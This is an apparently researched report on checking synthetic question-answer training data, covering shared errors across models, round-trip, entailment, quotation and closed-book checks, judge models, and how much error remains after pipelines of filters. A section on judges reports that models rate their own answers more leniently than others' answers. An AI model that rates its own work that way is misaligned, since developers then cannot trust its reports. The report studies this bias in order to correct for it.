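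The main drawback of a probe is the labelling it requires, because a probe can perform much worse on data unlike its training examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score of a probe on the model's own states fell from 0.79 to 0.73 on self-consistent science errors when its training examples came from TriviaQA instead. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors using internal states outperformed sampling methods in five languages, but did poorly when trained only on English and tested on another language. Labelling some pairs from the target document collection is therefore safer than reusing a probe trained elsewhere.

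### Errors that models share

Other studies find much more overlap between models than the 9.6% figure suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, which had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

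The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues considered only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also included those that Llama got right. For example, suppose a second model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions that the first got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the first to 12 of the other 20. The models then agree on 60% of the questions they both got wrong, but the second repeats 12% of the first's errors. Wrong answers are also more likely to match by chance on multiple-choice questions, which have only a few wrong options.

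Models can be confident in the errors they share, and models from different companies also share errors. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about 5 expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 and chose the same wrong option on 10. The sample is small, and Ding notes that some of the official answers may be wrong, which would make two correct models look as if they shared an error.

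Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) took a majority vote of 15 models on legal questions. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions such a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence entails another, a skill that a verifier also needs when it compares an answer with a passage. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is

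k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges on the main dataset was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong. People had disagreed about many of these sentences, so a panel may do better on clearer cases, such as whether a passage gives a certain date.

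### What makes two models independent

Kim and colleagues found that models share more errors if they come from the same company, have the same base architecture or are similar in size. More accurate models also share more of their errors, even after accounting for those factors. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

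It is tempting to conclude that a developer should choose the most different verifier available, but accuracy matters at least as much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors were independent, 0.5% of false claims would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, about 2.9% would, and with 0.26, about 2.2%. If the weaker model also accepted only 5% and the correlation stayed at 0.36, about 2.0% would get past both.

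Those two correlations come from an experiment in which Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, using probes to read whether each model classed a claim as true. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, cross-family pairs accepted slightly more false claims than same-family pairs (8.9% against 8.4%). The results of Tan and colleagues fit this pattern. Replacing a 3B verifier with one of about 70B raised the AUROC by about 0.06, while changing the family made almost no difference.

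A developer choosing a verifier should therefore look for accuracy first, and prefer a different company when two candidates are about equally good.

Some errors that two models share can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that do this share an error. On three datasets, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check found 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their text output. It can't find the rest, because at least one model accepted the false claim and consistently rejected the true one.

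## How can a pair be checked against its source text?

A verifier can read a pair alongside its source passage and decide whether the two are consistent. The passage is better evidence than agreement among the generator's own samples, because the generator didn't write the passage and the two are unlikely to share a mistake. If the generator answers question (f) with 47 in every sample, the answer passes any self-consistency check, but the passage gives the years 1874 and 1931, which are 57 years apart.

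If the passage contains an error, checking against it will keep the false answer and reject the true one. The check also can't show whether anyone would ask a question such as (d), "According to the passage, what happened in 1968?" And the verifier can misread the passage, just as the generator can.

The table shows the probable results of six checks on the defective bridge pairs. The generated answer is an invented reason in (b), 94 years in (c), the strengthening of the main span in (d), Ines Kolb in (e) and 47 years in (f). The table assumes each question names the Harrow Bridge in full.

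| Check | (b) Steel arch | (c) Ferry in 1968 | (d) "According to the passage" | (e) "Opened in 1968" | (f) 47 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip check | Rejects | Uncertain | Keeps | Keeps | Rejects |
| Answerability classifier | Rejects | Uncertain | Keeps | Uncertain | Keeps |
| Entailment | Rejects | Uncertain | Keeps | Rejects | Uncertain |
| Quotation, matched by program | Uncertain | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
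| Closed-book test | Keeps | Keeps | Rejects | Keeps | Keeps |
| Judge with a checklist | Rejects | Uncertain | Rejects | Uncertain | Uncertain |

### The round-trip check

Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, introduced this check for short answers copied from a passage. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A model picks a short answer from the passage.
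2. Another model writes a question that fits the passage and the answer.
3. A third model receives the passage and the question, without the answer, and picks its own answer.
4. A program keeps the pair if the two answers match.

In one example, the passage mentions that Boston played in the first modern World Series in 1903. The question was "when did the red sox first go to the world series", and the chosen answer was "1903". The third model also picked "1903", so the pair was kept.

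Alberti and colleagues generated 8 million pairs with each of two sets of models, and the filter kept only 30% of one set and 40% of the other. In a small sample they checked by hand, 39% of the 46 pairs that passed were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 that failed. Pairs that passed were therefore more than twice as likely to be correct, but most of them were still wrong. If the sample is representative, the filter also removed between 38% and 49% of the correct pairs. Those models were far weaker than current generators, so the exact rates are out of date.

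Developers can now prompt a general language model to answer each question a second time, then discard the pair if the two answers differ. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Samuel, Aynaou and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 check its own pairs this way. The check takes little work to set up, but a model that made an error the first time may well repeat it. Filtering also had mixed effects on the models they trained. With one example in the prompt, it raised the share of exactly correct answers from 30.8% to 31.9% on questions about COVID-19, but lowered it from 32.2% to 30.8% on questions about policy documents. They suggest that the unfiltered pairs were more varied.

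Using a different model for the third step avoids some repeated errors. *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) recommends a checker that differs from the model being trained and is preferably stronger. It also makes sense for the checker to differ from the generator.

The prompt must also restrict the checker to the passage. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) describes a HotpotQA question that a model answered from memory. The model gave the same answer three times, with an agreement score of about 0.98, although the passages it was given were insufficient to answer the question. Even with the restriction, a model may consistently reply that it cannot determine the answer. A round-trip check should count that reply as a mismatch.

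Some versions don't compare answers. In *End-to-End QA on COVID-19* (2020), a model scores every stretch of the passage as a possible answer, and a program drops the question if the best score is below a threshold. This tests whether the passage seems to contain some answer to the question, so it would probably keep (f) with its wrong answer of 47.

### Deciding that two answers match

Exact matching works for answers copied from a passage, but it rejects "57" when the generated answer is "57 years". A looser rule measures shared words with the F1 score:

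F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of words in the new answer that also occur in the generated one, and R is the share of words in the generated answer that also occur in the new one. If the new answer is "57" and the generated one is "57 years", P is 1 and R is 0.5, so F1 is 0.67. But "The ferry ran for 57 years" and "The ferry ran for 47 years" share five of six words, so their F1 is 0.83. Any threshold low enough to accept the first pair, where the difference is harmless, also accepts the second, where a number is wrong. A program should therefore compare numbers by value, and longer answers need a judge.

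Model judges check answers fairly well. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a judge based on Qwen3-32B agreed with human labels on 92.67% of 300 answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. Nearly all of its errors were rejections of correct answers, for example because they were less specific than the official ones. It rejected 15% of the correct answers and accepted about 3% of the wrong ones. When filtering training data, rejecting a correct answer does less harm than accepting a wrong one.

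A round-trip check is better at testing whether an answer fits its question than whether the passage answers the question. In QGEval, Fu and colleagues included RQUGE, an automatic metric that answers the question and compares the result with the supplied answer. It correlated with human scores at 0.56 for fit to the answer but only 0.21 for answerability (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). One likely reason is that a model can pick the same plausible but wrong phrase each time when the passage contains no answer.

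### Answerability classifiers

An answerability classifier takes the passage and the question as input, without the generated answer, and estimates how likely the passage is to answer the question. Its training data must include unanswerable questions that look answerable.

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, collected 53,775 unanswerable questions for SQuAD 2.0. Crowdworkers wrote questions that a paragraph could not answer, but made sure the paragraph contained something of the type the question asked for. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling, without naming the treaty, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", and the plausible wrong answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

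Rajpurkar and colleagues read 100 of these questions to see what made them unanswerable. In 21, the writer had swapped a name, number or date for another. Another 20 used an antonym, and 4 set a condition that nothing in the paragraph met. Seven were answerable, so a classifier trained on this data learns from some wrong labels.

Question (e), "Who designed the bridge, which opened in 1968?", contains this kind of swapped date, so a classifier trained on SQuAD 2.0 may reject it, but a round-trip check would probably get "Ines Kolb" both times. The classifier can't catch the error in (f), because the question is sound and the classifier's input doesn't include the 47. The two checks therefore work well together.

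A developer can create unanswerable examples with less work by attaching a question to a different passage, as Alberti and colleagues did, but these are much easier to spot. In tests by Rajpurkar and colleagues, the best score on SQuAD 2.0 was 15.4 points lower than the best score on either of two sets with automatically made examples. A classifier can therefore score well on these easier examples and still miss a generator's subtler mistakes.

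Language models without special training can now judge whether a question is answerable from its source text, though they make mistakes. For ErrEval, Fu and colleagues asked four models whether SQuAD 2.0 questions were answerable. GPT-4o was right 84.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 Haiku 78.5%, Qwen3-8B 74.4% and Llama 3 8B 62.9%.

A simpler method measures only relevance. *AURA-QG* (K, Khadilkar and Bhattacharyya, 2025) splits a document into small units and has a model score each unit's relevance to the question. It counts the question as answerable if the best score exceeds a threshold. When people chose the better of two question sets, they preferred the set with more questions above the threshold in 17 of 24 cases, compared with 12 expected by chance. But a relevant sentence may not contain an answer. For example, the sentence naming Kolb is relevant to (b), but it gives no reason for a steel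 arch.

### Entailment

An entailment check combines the question and its answer into one statement, then tests whether that statement follows from the passage. For question (a), the statement is "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931".

Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, used three models to check a pair against its source text. The first turns the question and answer into a statement. The second rewrites the source sentence that contains the answer so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "It was designed by Ines Kolb" with "The Harrow Bridge was designed by Ines Kolb". The third predicts whether the rewritten sentence entails the statement.

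This check can catch false premises because the statement includes what the question takes for granted. Question (e) becomes "Ines Kolb designed the bridge, which opened in 1968", which the passage contradicts. In a real example from SQuAD 2.0, a model answered "Dyrrachium" when asked which naval base fell to the Normans. The passage mentions Dyrrachium as a naval base, but describes it falling to the Byzantines. The entailment model rejected the statement that it fell to the Normans.

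On SQuAD 2.0, the check rejected 78.5% of the answers to unanswerable questions and accepted 82.5% of the correct answers to answerable ones. If 50 of 1,000 pairs had unanswerable questions, a check with these rates would remove 39 of those 50 and 166 good pairs, reducing the share of bad pairs from 5% to about 1.4%. In the earlier example, a self-consistency check with an AUROC of 0.70 reduced the share only to 3.4% and discarded slightly more good pairs. The two results come from different data, but they suggest how much having the passage helps.

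Chen and colleagues also read 300 cases in which a version of the check disagreed with the dataset's labels. In some, the check rejected a correct answer that the text did not fully support. For instance, Ted Danson does play the bad guy in *The Good Place*, but the text gave only his character's name and role in the plot and did not say he was the villain. Such rejections, which are desirable for a developer who wants faithful pairs, made up 23 of 100 cases from one dataset and 42 of 100 from another.

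Other cases were real failures. The question "How old is the vice president of the United States?" and the wrong answer "Mike Pence" became "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States". That statement was true when he held the office, so a mismatched pair can pass the check. In 31 of the 300 cases, the sentence containing the answer lacked information that was elsewhere in the passage. Question (f) has the same problem because its two dates are in different sentences. Giving the entailment model the whole passage helps, but a small model may still be unable to subtract 1874 from 1931.

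### Verbatim quotations

A developer can also require the generator to quote the words that support each answer, and have a program search the passage for each quotation. The search takes very little compute and reliably detects invented quotations.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a paper about errors in research agents, includes a prompt with a strict version of this rule. The model must copy the smallest set of passages that covers the claim, including any typos and odd line breaks. According to the prompt, even minor rewording will lead to rejection.

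Models asked for supporting quotations don't always give exact or sufficient ones. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had models answer clinical questions with quotations from their sources, then checked whether each quotation was verbatim and fully supported the claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 24.9%, largely because it often misquoted. Claude Opus 5 quoted accurately but often included too little text to support the claim. The quotation "It was designed by Ines Kolb" has this weakness because it doesn't identify the bridge.

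A real quotation can fail to support an answer in other ways. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) distinguishes answers that leave out a critical qualifier, answers that state a cautious claim as certain, and answers whose source is only loosely related. For question (b), a generator could quote the sentence about Kolb, which has nothing to do with steel arches. For (f), it could quote both dates correctly and still get the subtraction wrong. For (e), the quotation would support the answer but not the date in the question.

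A program can confirm that the evidence exists, but a person or a judge model has to decide whether it is sufficient. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested judge models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on whether a source supported a claim. They agreed with one annotator on 80% to 90% of claims and with another on 90% to 95%. The two annotators had agreed with each other on 88% of a shared set, about as often as the judges agreed with them. GPT-5.2 was stricter than one annotator and flagged 12 claims that the annotator had accepted.

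### The closed-book test

In a closed-book test, a model gets the question without the passage. If it answers correctly, the question may be trivial, reveal its own answer, or concern a fact the model learned in training. If the model can't identify what the question refers to, as with (d), the question probably depends on the passage's wording.

Benchmark developers use this test to remove questions that models can answer from memory. *RECON* (2026) gave three models 1,604 questions without the source case files and removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that several models answered correctly. *SagaScale* (2026), a benchmark about novels, removed every question that any one model answered correctly, so it probably also removed some questions that a model had answered by a lucky guess.

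*OenoBench* (2026), a benchmark about wine, puts questions that can be answered without the source text in a separate group instead of discarding them. Its developers first limited these questions to 25% of the set, then raised the limit to 50% after finding that models classed more questions as answerable without the source than people did.

A correct closed-book answer is less of a problem in training data than in a benchmark, because the pair may teach the model little but isn't wrong. If the document is private, an incorrect closed-book answer isn't evidence of a fault either, so it is more useful to ask the model whether the question makes sense by itself. A developer could also look for cases where several models confidently contradict the passage, because these may reveal errors in the source.

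The closed-book test can't detect questions that are easy because they repeat the passage's wording. *Give me Some Hard Questions* (Bai, Harrigian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "What is the assessment of air?", written from a radiology report. A model can find the answer, "There is limited assessment for free air", just by matching words. A doctor would be more likely to ask whether there was any evidence of gastrointestinal perforation. Without the report, a model could answer neither question, so the test would treat them alike. Bai and colleagues told the generator to use no words from the report in its questions. This produced more of the harder kind, though some overlap remained, which a program can measure directly.

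### Sound questions that a verifier gets wrong

A wrong answer from a capable model can be a sign that the question is bad. Dittel, Clark and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Large Language Models for Evaluating Automatically Generated Questions* (2024), using 54 fill-in-the-blank questions from a chemistry textbook. Software other than a language model had written the questions, and all had passed human review. An automatic system then used student data to reject 27, either because too few students answered correctly or because more than one gave the question a thumbs-down.

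GPT-4 answered 11 of the 54 questions incorrectly without seeing the textbook. These errors identified 8 of the 27 questions (nearly 30%) that the student data had ruled out. With the surrounding paragraph in the prompt, GPT-4 made 8 errors, which identified 6 of the 27 (22%).

Some of the errors exposed questions with more than one good answer. In a sentence that began "One particularly characteristic ______ of waves", GPT-4 wrote "property", which fits as well as the textbook's word, "phenomenon". But the method missed most of the rejected questions, partly because students disliked some for other reasons. For example, GPT-4 easily filled in "peroxide" after "hydrogen", but students found that question unhelpful because it tested an incidental example.

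Such a filter also removes questions that are sound but hard. Three of the 11 questions that GPT-4 got wrong were acceptable according to the student data. The round-trip check has the same drawback. If the checker can't do the subtraction in (f), it will reject the pair even when the generated answer is 57. The filtered data then contains mostly questions that the checker can already answer, which is a particular problem for a developer who wants to train a stronger model.

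Some developers filter in the opposite direction because they want hard questions. *pdfQA* (2026) discards pairs that a small model, GPT-4o mini, can answer fully from the document. A developer who combines this filter with a round-trip check needs a much stronger model for the round trip, or few pairs will pass both. Reading some of the rejected pairs by hand would show how many good ones the filters discard.

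### Judges with a written checklist

A judge can check things that the other methods can't, such as whether a question sounds natural. A written checklist makes its task more specific. *DR Pixel* (2026), which builds questions from research papers, has rules that such a list could include. Questions must not use phrases such as "this method" or codes that have meaning only inside the paper. Each question must ask for exactly one answer, and the answer to a comparison question must name a winner. DR Pixel's developers discarded questions they could not reword to sound natural.

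A checklist like this would catch (d), but to catch (e) it would need an item about premises, such as "Does the question assume anything that the passage contradicts?" A model applying that item may also reject true premises, since Gemini 3 Flash rejected about a third of them in the tests by Wang, Shwartz and Gonen.

A developer can also check each item with a separate model call. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using one model to check whether a question is valid given the claims behind it, and another to check whether the source pages support the answer.

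### How well judges agree with people

Language models have done poorly at grading generated questions. In QGEval, Fu and colleagues compared GPT-4's answerability scores with human ones for 450 questions. The correlation was 0.30 when GPT-4 was given a direct prompt and 0.36 when it was given step-by-step instructions.

These figures partly reflect the human ratings in QGEval. People gave most of the questions top marks, so small disagreements had a large effect on the correlation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's correlation for answerability was 0.40 on QGEval and 0.67 on another set of generated questions.

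ErrEval tries to improve the scores by telling the judge which errors to look for. A small classifier first predicts which of ErrEval's error types a question contains, and the judge's prompt includes these predictions. This raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's correlation for answerability on QGEval from 0.40 to 0.46, and Llama 3 8B's from 0.21 to 0.34. GPT-4o improved by only about 0.01. The classifier predicted exactly the right set of errors for about 76% of the questions in a development set.

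Judges also tend to overrate flawed questions, which matters more for filtering. Among questions that people had scored 2 or lower out of 3 for answerability, Llama 3 8B gave 83.7% the top score. With the error predictions, it still gave 71.7% the top score. A developer who kept every question with top marks from this judge would keep most of the flawed ones. Llama 3 8B is small and old, and it was the weakest of the four models on SQuAD 2.0, so current judges probably do better. However, in the recent tests with 80% to 95% agreement, judges decided whether a source supports a claim, which may be easier than deciding whether a question is answerable.

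### Judges that favour their own output

Judges also tend to favour text from their own model, and the newest models still do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers to each. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias appeared whether or not the judges had a written list of grading criteria.

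*Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that simple measurements of self-preference can confuse bias with real differences in quality, since a good model's own answer may be the better one. Ansari and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer.

Ranking answers is different from deciding whether to keep a pair, but the bias also affects yes-or-no decisions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave judges criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a piece of code passed a test. They then calculated

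R = (rate of wrongly passing its own failures) / (rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' failures)

An R of 1 means no self-preference. On the coding tests, R was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its decisions, though, so its ratio compares small error rates. On a benchmark of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, most judges had an R close to 1. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias there but did not eliminate it.

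Judges may prefer their own output partly because of its writing style and partly because of what they are told about authorship. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections from a shared list of story constraints, which carried no trace of anyone's style. Without labels, the self-preference disappeared. A selection scored higher when it was labeled as the judge's own, even if the label was false. Ansari and colleagues found a slight effect in the opposite direction when they revealed the models' names, so the wording of the label may matter.

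Generated pairs carry the style of the model that wrote them, so hiding that model's name won't remove all of the bias. A developer should still leave the name out, because the judge doesn't need it. The bias is another reason to prefer a judge from a different company.

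## How do generation pipelines combine the checks, and how many errors remain?

A generation pipeline usually runs several checks in a row and keeps only the pairs that pass all of them. In published pipelines where people inspected the results, between about 1% and 16% of the items that passed were still defective. How much an extra check helps depends largely on whether it misses the same defective pairs as the earlier checks.

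### What two filters leave behind

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 pairs, of which 2,000 are defective, and a round-trip check removes 80% of the defective pairs and 10% of the good ones. That leaves 7,200 good pairs and 400 defective ones, an error rate of 5.3%.

The developer then adds a judge with the same two rates as the round-trip check. If the two checks' mistakes are unrelated, 6,480 good pairs and 80 defective ones remain, and the share of defective pairs falls to 1.2%.

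But the two checks' mistakes are probably related. For example, both may miss the false date in question (e), "Who designed the bridge, which opened in 1968?" Suppose half of the 400 remaining defective pairs have errors that both checks miss. The judge catches 80% of the other 200, so 240 defective pairs remain and the rate is 3.6%, three times as high as it would be if the mistakes were unrelated.

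The general formula for the residual error rate is

r = dm / (dm + (1 − d)k)

Here d is the share of defective pairs at the start, m is the share of defective pairs that pass every check, and k is the share of good pairs that pass every check. If the checks make unrelated mistakes, m and k are the products of the separate pass rates, so in the example m = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and k = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A blind spot in the judge raises m. If the judge can't detect the defects in a share b of the defective pairs that reach it, and passes a share m₂ of the others, it passes a share b + (1 − b)m₂ of them all. With b = 0.5 and m₂ = 0.2, this share is 0.6, so m rises from 0.04 to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

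Adding more checks that miss the same errors soon stops helping. In the example, a third check would lower the share of defective pairs from 3.6% to 3.4%, but a fourth would raise it to 3.7%. The fourth check would remove only about 6 of the 208 defective pairs left, while dropping 583 good ones.

Starting with fewer defects helps even when the checks share a blind spot. If only 5% of the raw pairs were defective, the round-trip check and the judge would leave 0.8% defective if they shared a blind spot and 0.3% if they didn't. A better generator or prompt can therefore help more than another filter.

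If each check looks at one pair at a time, the order of the checks affects only the cost, so it makes sense to run a program that searches for quotations before paying for a judge. When a step changes the pairs, the order also affects which errors remain, because a check that runs before a rewrite can't catch errors that the rewrite introduces.

### Quotations, duplicates and a trained grader

In *AttackQA*, Krishna (2024) built question-answer data from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods used in cyberattacks. Llama 3 8B wrote both the question and the answer for 30% of the final pairs. For another 50%, it answered questions that a program had made from templates. The program wrote both the questions and the answers for the remaining 20%.

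The pipeline had three quality controls. First, the generator had to support each answer with a quote from the document. The pipeline then removed duplicate questions, on the reasoning that a question that comes from two different documents isn't specific enough to either. An example is "When was its main span strengthened?" in a collection that covers several bridges. Finally, a separate model graded each question-answer pair.

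The quotations did not prevent most kinds of defect. Krishna scored 400 pairs by hand and found that almost a third deserved removal. The criteria covered ambiguous questions, incomplete answers and information from outside the document.

Untrained graders missed nearly all of these faults. Krishna set aside 80 of the scored pairs as a test, 26 of them bad. GPT-4o flagged 2 of the 26, and Llama 3 70B flagged none. After training on the other 320 pairs, Llama 3 70B kept 89% of the good pairs, and 84.2% of the pairs it kept were good, which leaves a residual error rate of about 16%. Those percentages imply that it kept 48 good pairs and 9 bad ones, so it caught 17 of the 26 bad pairs. Both models date from 2024, and a current grader would probably catch more without training, but training on a few hundred labels made a large difference.

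The rate for the finished dataset could be quite different. The grader rejected 29% of the hand-scored test pairs (23 of 80) but 12% of the full set, which it cut from 28,686 pairs to 25,335. Either the test pairs were worse than average or the grader was more lenient on the rest. Krishna could have found out which by scoring a sample of the pairs that the grader kept.

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) checks quotations and removes duplicates, but doesn't use a grading model. It accepts a question-answer pair if its quotations match the source closely enough, with a threshold of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. This tolerates small copying errors, including some that change a fact. For example, "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1932" would score about 0.97 if the source sentence said 1931. Human reviewers checked about 2,000 of the filtered questions and found about 85% valid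 on average. The figure varied by generator and reached 96% for OpenAI's o3 mini.

### Rewriting the prompt to raise the pass rate

A pipeline that rejects many items wastes the model calls that produced them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *C-FAITH* that only 62.5% of the items from their first prompt passed all their checks, so they used the rejections to improve the prompt.

Their dataset is a Chinese benchmark for measuring hallucination rather than a training set, which explains much of the low figure. Each item has a question, a correct answer, several deliberately wrong answers, and labels for the kind of error in each wrong answer. Of the items, 97.5% passed the check on the question and its correct answer, 88% passed the check on the wrong answers, and only 71% passed the check on the labels. The 97.5% pass rate is the relevant one for ordinary question-answer data.

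Qwen2-72B wrote the items and also checked them. In each round of improvement, it received the reasons for the rejections and proposed new versions of the prompt. One of the changes added an example to the definition of an error about times and places. The researchers kept the version whose items passed most often on documents set aside for comparing prompts. After two rounds, 88.4% of the items passed all three checks. A third round lowered this to 86.2%, so the researchers stopped and used the prompt from round two.

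Choosing a prompt by its pass rate favours whatever the verifier accepts, including defects it misses, so the pass rate can rise without the data getting better. People therefore have to check whether the data has improved.

Zhang and colleagues had annotators check 300 items from before verification and 300 from after. Accuracy rose from 96.3% (11 errors) to 98.7% (4 errors), a difference small enough that it could be chance. Like the verifier, the annotators judged each answer against text that the model had extracted from the document. If the extraction lost a qualifier or attached a date to the wrong event, both would probably accept the resulting error.

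### Votes among models

*WildSci* (Liu, Nathani and colleagues, 2026) uses a vote to sort questions by reliability. Its 56,000 multiple-choice questions come from papers in *Nature Communications*. A model writes three questions per paper, and a program removes those that refer to figures, tables or particular sections. A model then rewrites each remaining question and adds answer options, for example raising the number from 4 to 10.

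The vote comes after the rewriting, so it can catch errors that the rewriting introduced, like those in RealCompanion. A Qwen model and a Mistral model each answer the question four times without seeing the paper. They can also choose an extra option for unanswerable questions. If most of the eight responses choose that option, the pipeline drops the question.

To test the remaining labels, Liu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 500 questions on which all eight responses matched the label, and 500 on which only a majority did:

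| | All eight match | Majority match |
|---|---|---|
| Flash agrees with the label | 95.0% | 78.6% |
| Pro agrees with the label | 96.0% | 80.2% |
| Flash and Pro agree with each other | 94.0% | 80.6% |
| Share of those agreements that match the label | 98.9% | 88.8% |
| Pro rates the question unanswerable (separate samples) | 3.4% | 10.6% |

A label can be right even when one Gemini model disagrees with it, because Gemini can be wrong too. The label is more likely to be wrong when both Gemini models agree on a different answer. Based on the table, this happened for about 1% of the unanimous questions (94.0% × 1.1%) and 9% of the majority ones (80.6% × 11.2%). These percentages are only estimates of how many labels are wrong, since the two Gemini models can share an error.

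Keeping only the unanimous questions would give a developer cleaner but easier data. Gemini 2.5 Pro put 41% of the unanimous questions and 59% of the majority ones in its two hardest categories, which require at least university-level knowledge of the field. For a company's private documents, the voters would need to see the source passage, which would turn the vote into a repeated round-trip check.

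### Repeating every check

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, made acceptance much stricter by repeating three checks and keeping an answer only if it passed every time. They started from existing questions in maths, science and programming, so they filter answers, not questions. The same model writes the answers, checks them and is then trained on those that pass.

In the main setting, the model writes eight answers to each question. Each answer then goes through these checks:

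1. The model guesses the question from the answer, and a second call compares the guess with the real question. This resembles InterrogateLLM and catches answers that address something else.
2. The model looks for false facts, wrong calculations and faulty logic.
3. The model decides whether the answer is complete and solves the problem.

Each of the three checks runs five times, so an answer needs 15 favourable verdicts. The first check needs two calls per run, so checking an answer takes up to 20 calls. Generating and checking eight attempts takes up to 168 calls per question, or up to 8.9 million calls for the 53,125 maths questions.

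Requiring 15 favourable verdicts discards many good answers. If a correct answer had a 98% chance of passing each time, and the verdicts were independent, only 74% of correct answers would pass all 15. Almost no wrong answers would pass by luck, but those that the model consistently marks as correct would still pass.

This strictness works only when the model makes many attempts at each question. With eight answers per question, training Qwen3-4B on the accepted ones raised its average score on two maths contests by 8.4 percentage points. With one answer per question, the gain was 3.6 points when each check ran three times and 1.5 points when each ran five times. Lee and Liang explain that a strict filter can leave too little data when the model makes few attempts.

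Using different kinds of check also helped. Replacing the three checks with a single question about correctness, also asked five times, reduced the gain from 8.4 points to 4.9. The three checks used more calls in total, which may explain part of their advantage. Lee and Liang warn that training on a model's own output can still reinforce its systematic mistakes.

### Keeping questions of the right difficulty

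Some pipelines select for difficulty as well as quality. For each computer science paper, the Autodata system of Kulikov and colleagues at Meta looks for a question that a strong model answers well and a weak model answers badly, because the weak model would learn little from a question it can already answer.

Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, runs the process and does most of the work. It reads a paper and writes some background, a question, a reference answer and a *rubric*, a list of about 13 weighted criteria for scoring answers. It then checks the question for problems such as background text that gives away the answer. If the question passes, the weak solver (Qwen3.5-4B) and the strong solver (Qwen3.5-397B) each answer it three times, and Kimi-K2.6 scores their answers against the rubric. The system keeps the question only if

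- the strong solver averages at least 0.65 out of 1
- the weak solver averages below 0.5
- the gap between them is at least 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

If any condition fails, Kimi-K2.6 gets a report on what went wrong and writes an entirely new question from another angle. (The prompt in the paper's appendix has looser limits. It lets the weak solver average up to 0.65 and the strong solver as little as 0.60.)

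Accepted questions took 6.6 rounds on average. In 80% of the failed rounds the question was too easy for the weak solver, and in 13% the strong solver could not answer it reliably. The first attempt was usually a broad question about the paper's main idea. Later questions were about particular steps of an algorithm or the reasons for a result.

The selection had a large effect on difficulty. With ordinary one-pass generation, the weak solver averaged 0.677 and the strong one 0.696, so the questions hardly distinguished them. On the accepted questions the averages were 0.458 and 0.772.

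The system accepted about 2,800 questions from more than 10,000 papers. A final quality check by Kimi-K2.6 then cut these to 1,300, removing questions that referred to details of the paper a reader wouldn't have, gave too little background, or had badly formed rubrics. More than half failed even though the process had already included a quality check. Either the final check was stricter or the model's judgments varied from one run to the next.

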